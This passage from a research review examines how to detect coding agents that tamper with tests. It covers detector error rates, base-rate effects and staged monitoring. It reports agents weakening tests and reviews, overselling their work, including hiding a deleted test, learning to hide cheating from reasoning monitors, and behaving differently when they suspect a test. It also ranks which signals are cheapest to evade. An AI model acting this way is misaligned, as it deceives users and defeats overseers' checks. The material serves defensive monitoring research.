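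| Intended false-positive rate | Actual false-positive rate | Cheats caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% |

These thresholds, set on the deception data, did not carry over to code. An operator who expected false alarms on one in ten honest runs would have had them on four in ten.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a worse case from a study of agents that encounter malicious instructions in the data they read. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at the threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent checks will raise at least one in about 40% of honest sessions.

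### Other models and unfamiliar cheats

*hacktrace* repeated the detection study on Llama-3.1-8B with editable tests and fitted new probes to that model's internal states. The file features alone scored 0.995 and the full monitor scored 0.987, so adding the internal states made detection slightly worse. The main probe scored 0.920, less than the 0.942 from checking whether the agent had changed the test file. Almost all of Llama's cheats were test edits, which are easy to find by comparing files.

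Probes can also miss kinds of cheating that were absent from their training data. When the researchers left test tampering out of the training examples, the main probe's AUROC for detecting it fell from 0.968 to 0.764. Leaving out hard-coding made almost no difference, perhaps because the data still included special-casing of the visible inputs, which is very similar. A probe trained on examples of hard-coding, which are easy to collect, therefore can't be relied on to detect weakened tests.

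### Who can use these classifiers

Only someone who runs the model can read its internal states. A company that uses Claude or GPT through a provider's interface receives the text and tool calls, so it can use file features or a probe on whole traces, but not the full monitor.

One way around this is to feed the finished trace through an open-weight model and probe that model's internal states instead of the agent's. *AgentDecept* (2026) does this with GLM-4.7-Flash to look for false claims, concealment and evasive wording. However, these states come from a model reading the trace, so they may not contain anything the agent left out of it.

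*hacktrace* includes one test of this approach, in which Qwen3-8B read a different Qwen model's solutions to a new set of programming tasks. The main probe scored only 0.634, while an alternative that combined the tokens differently scored 0.917. The main probe had done best in checks on the training data, so an operator who relied on those checks would have chosen the worse of the two.

None of these studies tested a classifier on coding sessions from working repositories. *hacktrace* contains no user requests to change what the program should do, and it labels weakening a test as cheating even though the prompt allowed the agent to edit the tests. A classifier trained on such data has no examples of a requested change making a test obsolete, as a request to support decimal commas does to the old price test.

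## False alarms and how to combine signals

When innocent sessions vastly outnumber those with tampering, even a detector that flags only 5% of innocent sessions will raise mostly false alarms.

### From error rates to precision

Precision depends on three numbers: the base rate *b*, the true-positive rate *t* and the false-positive rate *f*. Flagged tampering sessions make up *b* × *t* of all sessions, and flagged innocent ones make up (1 − *b*) × *f*, so

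precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose agents tamper with tests in 190 of 10,000 sessions (1.9%). A detector with a true-positive rate of 82% catches about 156 of them. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags about 491 of the 9,810 sessions without tampering, so only 24% of its alarms are real. The table repeats the calculation with a lower false-positive rate and with a lower base rate.

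| Base rate | False-positive rate | Tampering caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 5% | 156 | 491 | 24% |
| 1.9% | 1% | 156 | 98 | 61% |
| 0.2% | 5% | 16 | 499 | 3% |

These calculations are illustrative, because their inputs come from different populations. The 1.9% is the rate of a broader category of misconduct in real sessions. The 82% comes from the judge that Bercovich and colleagues tested on benchmark tasks, with agents instructed to cheat. A labelled dataset such as MALT can't supply the missing base rate either, as METR (2025) itself warns.

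In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that detects break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits such systems. The same limit applies here, since raising the true-positive rate from 82% to 100% would lift precision only from 24% to 28%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate must fall to about *b* × *t*, which is 1.6% at the higher base rate and 0.16% at the lower one.

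A detector that never changes therefore loses precision as models cheat less often. The detector with 82% detection and 5% false positives would have a precision of 73% at the cheating rate Gray Swan measured for Claude Opus 5 (14.1%), 41% at the rate for Opus 5.5 (4.1%) and 12% at the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%). The number of false alarms stays nearly the same, so reviewers spend almost as much time on them while finding far fewer real cases of cheating.

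### The false-positive rate depends on the innocent sessions

Published evaluations rarely reveal this problem because their test sets contain many positive cases. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' traces. Most looked for hijacked agents, which follow instructions planted by an attacker in the data they read. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share. When the researchers set the share to 2%, a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each correct alarm.

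That detector flagged 12% of ordinary innocent traces and 39% of "hard negatives", innocent traces that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if every innocent session were ordinary and 3.9% if every one were a hard negative. A stronger model did not remove the problem. A published monitoring prompt running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 3.8% of innocent traces on one benchmark and 31% on another, which gives a precision of 32% with the first rate and 5% with the second.

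The hard cases are sessions in which the user changes what the code should do, like the shop's move to decimal commas. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 30% of these sessions and 1% of ordinary ones, and one innocent session in ten is a hard case. The overall false-positive rate is then 3.9%, and more than three-quarters of the false alarms come from the hard cases. A company that tested the judge only on bug fixes would expect a rate of 1%.

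A threshold for sessions has to come from false-alarm rates measured on whole sessions, not individual tool calls. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a study of detecting the moment when an agent gives in and leaks information, a threshold that flagged 5% of innocent tool calls put at least one flag in 59% of episodes. If the errors had been independent, 69% of episodes would have had a flag, so the flags clustered a little, but an operator who stopped the agent at every flag would still have stopped most episodes.

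### How often agents weaken checks in real sessions

The best evidence on real use comes from Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for studying AI systems. Its staff searched about 8,600 coding sessions for two behaviours (Zhang, 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). "Monitor evasion" means weakening a review or check without the user's permission. "Overselling" means telling the user that work is more complete or better tested than the trace supports.

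About 5,000 of the sessions came from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection from open-source developers who had installed a tool that records their agents' sessions and links them to commits. The collection has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them with Claude Code, from more than 700 repositories. These developers volunteered to publish their logs, so they may not resemble programmers in a company. The other sessions in the study were Transluce's own.

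Transluce built one judge for each behaviour. Claude Fable drafted the judges' instructions from a short description and annotated examples, and the researchers rewrote the drafts. They tried the judges on 100 random sessions, read the cases marked severe and compared the results with a small set of human-labelled sessions. Then they had GPT-5.6 Sol write the best case for the agent's innocence in every session marked severe and decide whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again. Claude Opus 5 did the final judging.

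The instructions for monitor evasion are close to the two conditions for test tampering. The judge must find a check that applies to the work and an act that weakened it, then look for permission. Disabling tests, loosening assertions and lowering a coverage threshold all count as weakening, but repairing a faulty test does not, provided the test can still catch what it was meant to catch. The user must have known what they were approving, so "Just get it done" is not enough to count as permission. Telling the user about the act or undoing it later does not excuse it.

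A case was severe if the act was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into the main branch.

| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

In one of the overselling cases, the agent had to update a project's integration tests, which check that several components work together. It deleted a failing test that it had not managed to convert, and noted this in its reasoning. In its report, it told the user that the integration tests were converted and listed 16 conversions in the test file, but did not mention the deletion. Either a search for missing tests or a comparison of the report with the diff would have revealed the deletion.

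The 1.9% measures severe evasion of any kind, so it can't be used as a rate of test tampering. It includes agents that skipped a code review, and agents that removed the protection on a main branch, merged their work and then restored it. It omits tampering that was not severe, and a case like the deleted test can be classified as overselling instead. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had detailed review rules for an agent to break. Excluding that user would lower the rate to about 1%, unless the user also supplied a large share of the sessions.

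Zhang gives no error rates for the judges. If the evasion judge wrongly marked even 1% of innocent sessions as severe, about half of the 1.9% marked severe would be false alarms. The results from Transluce's own sessions make an error rate that high unlikely, since a rate that rounds to 0.0% means at most one flag in 3,671 sessions. But many of those sessions may have had no review rules to break, so the judge would have had little to flag by mistake. The number of missed cases is harder to bound. The judge's instructions were to treat anything unclear as not severe, and much was unclear. For example, agents often said that a failing test had nothing to do with their change but seldom checked.

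### Innocent causes and what clears them

Each kind of honest work tends to trigger particular signals, so a detector can check whether that kind of work explains a signal before raising an alarm.

| Innocent cause | Signal it triggers | Evidence that clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed or moved test | Missing test | A test with the same assertions elsewhere in the new version, which the test runner still runs |
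| Obsolete test | Missing or disabled test | The code it called is gone, and a person asked for or made that removal |
| Wrong test | Changed expected value; fail, edit, pass pattern | A specification or bug report from before the session that supports the new value |
| Flaky test | New skip marker or retry setting | The original test gives different results when the detector reruns it on unchanged code |
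| Deliberate CI policy | `allow_failure`, a lower coverage threshold or a narrower selection of tests | A maintainer's request or a written project rule that covers this job |
| Authorised behaviour change | Changed assertion; the original test fails on the new code | The user's request, and a new test that checks the behaviour requested |

The studies of deleted tests, disabled tests, failing builds and CI settings showed that none of these causes is rare among human developers. Software can recognize a harmless rename on its own. It can also show that a test is flaky, but that explains only why the test failed, and the agent still needs permission to disable it. The other four causes depend on what a person wanted, so the evidence for them has to come from something the agent could not have written.

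### Cheap checks first

Looking for all this evidence in every session would be slow and expensive. A detector can instead work in stages, each of which passes on only the sessions it cannot clear:

1. **Rules** compare the repository before and after the session and search the log for missing tests, new skip markers, weaker assertions, changed CI settings and the fail, edit, pass pattern.
2. **Re-execution** runs the original tests on the new code, the edited tests on the old code, and the build under the old settings.
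3. **A judge** reads the user's request beside the evidence collected so far.
4. **A person** decides the cases that the judge flags.

In the shop's bug-fix session, the rules flag a changed expected value. Re-execution then shows that the original test fails on the final code, while the edited test passes on the faulty code. The judge finds nothing in the request to justify the edit, and a person confirms the tampering. The rules and re-execution also flag the decimal-comma session, but the judge should clear it because of the user's message.

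The rules have to flag sessions liberally, because no later stage can recover a session that they clear. *Pre-Crime for Agents* shows this risk in one option it considered, which was to halt an agent only when both a probe and a text-based check flagged it. At strict thresholds the text check missed most leaks, so requiring both flags meant missing leaks that the probe had caught.

This example uses the same 10,000 sessions and 1.9% base rate, and assumes, for illustration, that the rules catch 95% of tampering and flag 20% of innocent sessions. The rules send about 2,140 sessions to the judge, which has the same 82% catch rate and 5% false alarm rate as before. If the judge's errors are independent of the rules' errors, the rates multiply, so the two stages together catch 78% of tampering (0.95 × 0.82) and flag 1% of innocent sessions (0.20 × 0.05). That is 148 real cases and 98 false alarms,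 a precision of 60%. Compared with the judge alone, the two stages miss eight more real cases but raise 393 fewer false alarms, and the judge reads about a fifth as many sessions.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated security testing, expresses this with likelihood ratios. A detector's likelihood ratio is its true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate. Here it is 4.75 for the rules and 16.4 for the judge. The odds of tampering before any check are 190 to 9,810. Multiplying them by both ratios gives about 1.5 to 1, the same 60% probability.

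Independence is a generous assumption. The rules flag innocent sessions in which somebody changed a test, and those are the sessions most likely to confuse a judge. Suppose the judge still flags 5% of innocent sessions overall, but its mistakes fall more heavily on the ones that the rules have passed on:

| Judge's false-positive rate on innocent sessions that the rules flagged | False alarms | Precision |
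|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 98 | 60% |
| 15% | 294 | 33% |
| 25% (all its mistakes fall there) | 491 | 23% |

In the last row, the rules only save money on judging. Precision is slightly lower than for the judge alone because the rules drop eight real cases without removing any false alarms.

Adding more judges is a poor remedy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers' families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

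9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel. The task was not code review and the models are now old, so the 2.2 figure may not carry over. Still, using models from different companies is the usual way to get independent errors, and here it provided little independence.

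*Agentic Security* goes further and argues that two prompts to the same model amount to one detector. A classifier that Anthropic runs to approve or block an agent's actions in place of the user suggests this is too strong. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its two stages, which give the same model the same input except for the final instruction. The first stage answers yes or no immediately and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length about whatever the first has blocked.

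| | Innocent actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Letting the same model think for longer cut false alarms to about a twentieth of their earlier level. It also missed more cases, though this result is based on only 52 real examples. As it stands, the classifier would not catch most test tampering, because it allows edits inside the project folder without checking them.

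Its design does offer lessons for a tampering judge. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but removes the agent's own explanations, because they might bias its decision. A version without the user's messages missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked some that users had clearly requested. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as consent to an action it did not cover. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not cover overwriting the branch's history. A tampering judge could similarly mistake "get the tests passing" for permission to tamper with the tests.

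Re-execution is more promising as an independent check because its errors have different causes. It fails when a library has disappeared or no test runs the changed lines, and neither depends much on how persuasive the agent's explanation is. When it cannot run, the detector should record "could not check" rather than "innocent". *Agentic Security* makes this point about failed security tests, and argues that successful attempts are overrepresented among those a tool cannot score.

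### The queue for human review

An operator can convert these rates into hours of review. At ten minutes per alarm, the judge alone would produce about 108 hours of review for 10,000 sessions, and the two stages would produce about 41 hours if their errors were independent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this conversion because a percentage without an expected number of cases is not a policy. In *StepShield* (2026), which looks for rogue actions by agents, simple rules settled 74% of steps and sent 26% to a judge. That share changed by less than two percentage points across rogue rates from 1% to 20%. The size of the queue therefore depends mostly on the amount of innocent work, and a drop in tampering would barely reduce it.

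Reviewers should also read some sessions that the detector cleared, to learn what it misses. Choosing these at random wastes effort. In the two-stage example, about 42 of the 9,750 cleared sessions involve tampering, so a random sample of 200 would contain about one. A sample of 200 sessions that the rules flagged but the judge cleared would contain three or four. Reviewers should still read a few sessions that the rules cleared, since new tampering methods are likely to appear there.

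Human review is also imperfect. Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic reports that people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* adds that the block rate of auto mode's classifier stayed flat however long a session ran. A steady rate doesn't guarantee good decisions, but it suggests giving human reviewers a few difficult cases instead of many easy ones.

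### What an error costs

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after the flag.

Blocking a merge on a false alarm delays honest work, while a miss can leave a weak test in the repository for years. With 491 false alarms for 156 real cases, blocking is worthwhile if a miss does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.2%, a miss would have to do 30 times as much harm. Operators can also make false alarms less disruptive. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another way, and the system calls for a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. A merge check could similarly prompt the agent to restore the original test or point to the user's permission.

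**Filtering training data.** A developer can remove flagged runs before a model learns from them. Misses do more harm than false alarms in this use, because a miss rewards cheating and a false alarm only discards one honest run among thousands. With the 5% detector, filtering would cut the share of tampering in the remaining runs from 1.9% to 0.4% and lose 5% of the honest ones, which is worthwhile even at 24% precision. However, the honest runs lost are not a random sample. If the filter removes most runs in which an agent correctly rewrote an obsolete test, the model gets little practice at doing so. Penalising flagged runs is riskier than dropping them, because the model can learn to avoid the detector, and *hacktrace* concludes that a monitor used this way must keep its scores meaningful as the model changes.

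**Scoring a benchmark.** False alarms distort the published result even when nobody is blocked. Suppose one model tampers in 1.9% of runs and another in 0.2%. The 5% detector flags 6.5% of the first model's runs and 5.2% of the second's, so a ninefold difference looks like a small one. If the organisers know the detector's error rates, they can correct for them:

estimated rate = (share flagged − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

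The correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate. If the real rate is 6% and the organisers believe it is 5%, they will estimate a tampering rate of 3.2% for the model that tampers in 1.9% of runs. When tampering is rare, it is safer for a person to check every flag.

Organisers also have evidence that a company lacks. Gabor and colleagues suggest using held-out tests before a judge, as a filter that takes little compute. This suits scoring, where a cheat that fails the tests gets no credit anyway, but a study of how often models try to cheat would miss the failed attempts. The grader's records matter even more. Without them, the transcript-only judge that Zheng and colleagues tested missed 65% of exploits and flagged 62.5% of legitimate runs. At those rates, a run the judge flagged was less likely to be an exploit than one it cleared.

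## Agents that know a detector is watching

The error rates reported so far come almost entirely from agents that had no reason to avoid the detector. An agent can gain such a reason in three ways. Someone can tell it about the detector, for example in a project's rules or in the message explaining a blocked merge. A developer can train it against the detector by lowering its reward whenever the detector flags a run. Or the agent can infer from the task that somebody is probably testing it.

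An agent that has been told about a detector may change what it writes or does in that session. Training against the detector can produce the same change in every session, even if the model has no information about the detector, because it reinforces whatever the detector fails to flag. An agent that suspects it is being evaluated may behave well during the evaluation and cheat afterwards. The detector can then be accurate on every evaluation run, yet its results can misrepresent how the agent behaves in ordinary use.

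### Training against a monitor of written reasoning

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* how OpenAI had monitored one of its models during training. GPT-4o checked for runs in which the agent bypassed the tests without writing working code. Two tricks had spread to nearly every training task, and the researchers could count them reliably afterwards with a simple text search. GPT-4o caught 95% of these cases when it could read the agent's reasoning, and 60% when it had only the actions and final output.

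The researchers then tried using a judge to train a less advanced model not to cheat. They gave it small repositories with failing tests and rewarded it when all the tests passed. They told it not to edit the tests but did not prevent it from doing so. To count cheats without relying on the judge, they restored the original tests and ran them on the model's code, which is the T0-on-C1 half of the cross-execution check. They counted a run as cheating if the code passed the edited tests but failed the originals.

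Under the plain reward, the model cheated more and more, and did so openly. Halfway through training, a judge that read only the model's reasoning caught almost every case. In another copy of the experiment, a run earned the reward only if it also avoided triggering the judge. At first, the model trained this way solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the one trained on the plain reward. But it kept cheating at a significant rate, and with more training the judge's detection rate fell to nearly zero because the model's reasoning no longer contained evidence of the cheating.

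That judge read no diffs or tool calls, and Baker and colleagues accept that cheats this simple could escape it only for that reason. The experiment shows that training can remove the evidence from the reasoning, but not that comparing the old and new tests would have failed. The researchers' own count of the cheats relied on the original tests, and it still worked after the judge had stopped working.

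### Why light training helps and heavy training backfires

A run's expected reward under this scheme is the chance that it passes multiplied by the chance that the judge doesn't flag it. Take three ways of handling a failing test, with invented numbers:

| Approach | Passes | Flagged | Reward without the judge | Reward with the judge | Reward with the original tests restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
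| Honest repair | 60% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Test edit, openly reasoned | 95% | 95% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Test edit, nothing in the reasoning | 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |

Without the judge, both open and silent cheating earn more reward than honest work. With the judge, open cheating earns the least and silent cheating the most. Nearly all cheats are open early in training, so the model mostly moves towards honest repair. But the rare silent cheats each earn more than an honest attempt, so with enough training they become the most common behaviour. Restoring the tests, as in the last column, prevents this by removing the reward for editing them, whatever the agent wrote about the edit.

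Baker and colleagues also tried leaving the judge out of training and using it afterwards to reject flagged solutions, with up to 32 attempts per task. From about a quarter of the way through training, the model trained against the judge got far more cheats past it than the ordinary model did. Few of the ordinary model's cheats were ever accepted, though by midway through training it often failed to produce any solution the judge would accept. For most operators, getting no answer is better than getting a hidden cheat. They concluded that developers may do best to leave the reasoning out of the reward and keep it for monitoring, even if the resulting model is slightly worse or more expensive to run.

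They also warned that developers who fix only the loopholes a monitor finds may end up favouring the cheats it misses. They had found no evidence of this.

### Penalising or filtering flagged runs

*Steering RL Training* compares penalising flagged runs with filtering them out when training Qwen3-4B. The model can cheat by replacing the function that runs its tests, a loophole that Wong and colleagues also studied. Each setting had three training runs of 200 steps. With no intervention, the trained model cheated on 79% of problems.

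| Monitor | Flagged runs penalised | Flagged runs filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Probe on internal states | 0% cheating | One run in three learned to cheat |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge | Still gave protection | Two runs in three learned to cheat |

Filtering left some cheating even with a perfect monitor, probably because the monitor flagged only successful cheats. The model also wrote replacement test functions alongside correct solutions. Nothing discouraged this, and it became more common. A penalty seems to have suppressed this behaviour too.

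Penalties and filtering both hurt the model's coding, and penalties did more damage when the monitor was wrong. The judge caught 85% to 95% of cheats during training, but its overall accuracy was only about 50%, so it must have flagged many honest solutions. Across monitors of equal accuracy, filtering reduced performance slightly less than penalties did.

Penalties look better in these results than in the OpenAI study, but the two barely conflict. Qwen3-4B had its written reasoning switched off, so it had none to sanitise, and it trained for only 200 steps. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training, while in the others it hardly changed. This hints at evasion, but there were too few runs with cheating to tell whether the model had learned to exploit the monitor's weaknesses.

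### Making the reasoning informative again

A model's reasoning can become less useful to a monitor even when training doesn't penalise it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports that in two mathematical settings, rewarding only the task made a monitor of the reasoning much less accurate. Adding the monitor to the reward reduced its accuracy further in those settings and also reduced it in a third, which used short programming problems. An extra reward based on mutual information, a measure of how much the reasoning reveals about the output, counteracted this.

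*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) applies a similar reward as a repair, to a model that had already learned to hide its cheating on the programming problems:

| State of the model | Cheats flagged | Other runs flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training against the monitor | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.5 |
| After further training for informative reasoning | 54.5% | 20.1% | 2.7 |
| The same, while keeping the model close to a reference version | 37.4% | 3.9% | 9.6 |

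In the first row, the monitor flagged cheating runs half as often as other runs, so a flag was, if anything, weak evidence of innocence. The version in the last row catches fewer cheats than the one above it but is much more useful, because its flags are evidence of cheating. The repair is only partial, since this version still misses more than 60% of the cheats.

Another method, which takes fewer resources, is to change the prompt used in training. In a small experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on 130 examples of cheating that a judge had failed to spot in the reasoning. Afterwards the judge caught 33.6% of the model's cheats. In another version, the researchers added an instruction to the training examples not to mention contradictions between the tests and the specification, then removed it for the evaluation. The judge then caught 59.3%. The idea is that training links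 the secrecy to the instruction, so the model stops being secretive when the instruction is removed.

The summary of that experiment reports this gain alongside a fall in the cheating rate from 5.4% to 3.1%, but different prompts produced the two results. The prompt that raised detection to 59.3% left cheating at 5.6%, and the one that cut cheating to 3.1% raised detection only to 40.2%. The detection rate before any fine-tuning was 49.7%, so the net gain at 59.3% was about ten percentage points. If the researchers generated one solution per problem in each of their four settings, each of these detection rates is based on fewer than 40 cheating solutions.

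### Agents instructed to avoid the monitor

The best evidence on how current models behave when they know of a monitor comes from tests that instruct them to evade it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding coded messages in its reasoning.

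Tests that instruct a model to evade detection show what it can do, but a coding agent in a company's repository would rarely receive such an instruction. OpenAI's other tests found Astra better behaved than Sol, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But Astra is also harder to monitor, so fewer flags may not mean less misbehaviour. If the monitor caught half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour, the number of correct flags would halve even if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol.

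The trend continued with the next release, GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both new models were also more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, which weakens another source of evidence about tampering. Mowshowitz thinks monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular sabotage attempts, for now. The problem extends beyond OpenAI's models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

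### Agents that suspect a test

The system card also reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Evaluation awareness means recognising that a task is a test. It affects how often an agent cheats while a detector is monitoring it, which can mislead an operator even if the detector makes no mistakes.

Suppose an agent recognises a share *a* of test runs as tests, cheats at rate *c*₁ in those and at rate *c*₂ in the rest. The measured rate is then

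*a* × *c*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *c*₂

peralice's tentative rates for Claude Fable 5.2 were 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark and 34% when it didn't. If those were the two rates, and the agent recognised 80% of a benchmark's tasks for what they were, the benchmark would report about 12%, roughly a third of the rate in ordinary work. The true gap could be larger, since the model may have recognised some of the unlabelled runs too.

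Awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. The DeepSeek model in Gui's study searched for the answer anyway. But the difference between the two rates matters more than its direction. A company that wants to know its base rate needs a sample of its own sessions, as Transluce used, because a detector can't find cheating that an agent puts off until later.

### What each signal costs to avoid

Some evidence disappears when an agent changes a few words, and some only when it does the work. That gives a rough ranking, from cheapest to avoid to most expensive:

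| Signal | What has to change for it to disappear | Cost to an agent that wants to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning and final report | The wording | Almost none, since the code and tests stay the same |
| Patterns in the tool-call log | The sequence of actions | Low |
| Visible changes to tests or their settings | The way the agent gets its pass | Moderate, since the cheat has to move into the code |
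| Original tests, run outside the agent's reach | The code's results on known inputs | Higher, since each tested input needs the right answer |
| Held-out tests, also run out of reach | The code's results on unknown inputs | Highest, often as much as doing the task |

The ranking is inferred from how the signals work, and nobody has measured it directly. The top row has the strongest support, from experiments that trained models against monitors of their reasoning. There is also good evidence that cheating moves from the tests into the code. In the monitored training run, OpenAI's standard practice was to stop agents from modifying the tests and the testing framework. Some agents instead wrote placeholder code where the tests covered little, or changed libraries that the tests depended on. All 55 cheats by Ghosh's agents were also in the code.

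In the shop example, restoring `test_thousands_separator` undoes any edit to that test, but an agent can still pass it with one line that special-cases "1,299.00". With twenty held-out prices, special-casing would be hopeless and removing the commas would be much easier. This only works where the held-out tests cover the behaviour, and Dipongkor and colleagues found that gaps in coverage are common in existing tests.

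Internal states are hard to place in the ranking. An agent can't reword them as it can its reasoning, but training can change them, and *Steering RL Training* cites earlier work in which models learned to evade probes. A probe is therefore safer when the developer doesn't use its output in the training reward.

### Restoring and protecting test files

To restore the tests, the operator saves the test files, snapshots and test-runner settings before the session, somewhere the agent can't write. When the agent finishes, a separate machine copies its code, replaces the agent's versions of those files with the saved ones, and runs the suite. The agent's changes to those files then have no effect on the result, but they remain in the diff, so a reviewer can still see what the agent tried.

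Overwriting the agent's test files with the old versions interferes with any task that changes what the tests should require, such as the move to decimal commas, a requested rename or the correction of a mistyped expected value. It also discards new tests that the agent added to an existing file, and those may be the only tests of a new feature. It's better to run the old and new versions separately and send any differences in their results to review. Relying on the old version alone is safe only for a benchmark or training task whose tests are known to be right.

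Test files can be protected earlier by making them read-only during the session. An attempted edit then fails, and the log records the refused write, which is useful evidence if someone keeps the log. But the agent also can't update tests after a rename, regenerate a snapshot after a redesign, or repair a faulty test. If it must pass a faulty test that it can't edit, it has an incentive to write code that fits the test's error. ImpossibleBench's instructions tell the agent to stop and report the contradiction between the test and the specification, and a working repository needs to give the agent the same option.

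A workable compromise is to protect existing tests by default, let the agent add new files, and have a person unlock particular tests when the task requires it. Unlocking also creates a record of permission that the agent didn't write. The protection should also cover the test-runner and CI settings, and the operator should check for changes to anything else the tests load. These measures don't prevent the agent from special-casing the tests in the program itself.

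### Whether rejection deters other agents

Vaid's 17 preregistered experiments on agents that share a record of each other's work came close to testing whether agents stop cheating once they see a detector reject a cheat. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, so an agent could either report the faulty test or break the rule against getting around it.

The cheating rate was 94% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 4% among those whose record held only honest work. Some of that gap may come from the problems, because a team is more likely to have a cheat on record if its problem is easy to cheat on. Vaid ruled out this explanation by planting the records, and a single accepted cheat still raised the rate from 44% to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs that included an accepted cheat.

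Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against other agents copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw those cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 (34%) cheated anyway. In a separate experiment, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Reversing an earlier acceptance and adding a line that said an audit had penalised the teammate cut copying from 96% to 68%.

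Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably contribute. Agents take an acceptance as permission, which is why the label makes such a difference. The record also shows them how to cheat, since even a rejected cheat contains code that passes the faulty test when every correct solution fails it. Honest warnings helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted.

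These experiments test how agents respond to seeing a rejected cheat. They don't show whether an agent that expects a reviewer to read its own work will cheat less or hide its cheating better. The reviewer experiment also used only GPT-5.6 Luna. For a shared repository, Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Keeping rejected cheats out of the record that other agents read also seems sensible, but it hasn't been tested.

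### Which detectors have faced an aware agent

Few of the detectors described so far have met an agent with a reason to avoid them.

| Detector | Agent told of it or ordered to evade it | Agent trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor of written reasoning | Yes, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded it | Yes, and detection fell to almost nothing |
| Judge that reads the code | No | Yes, in one small model, with mixed results |
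| Probe on internal states | No | Yes, in the same small model, where penalties worked and filtering sometimes failed |
| Patterns in the tool-call log | No | Yes, by the Qwen Team, but the same monitor measured the outcome |
| Original or held-out tests | No | In effect, whenever they supply the training reward |
| Searches for missing or disabled tests, assertion comparisons, mutation scores and CI linters | No | No |

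The tools in the last row mostly come from research on human developers, who had no detector to avoid. The tools' published precision is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform on an agent that is trying to evade them. Ghosh's judge caught every scripted cheat, but that result doesn't show how it would handle such an agent, because a script doesn't adapt to the judge.

Agents have had the most exposure to original and held-out tests, because training on such tests rewards whatever passes them. The most common behaviour in the Qwen Team's review was overfitting to visible tests, which gives some idea of what this training produces.

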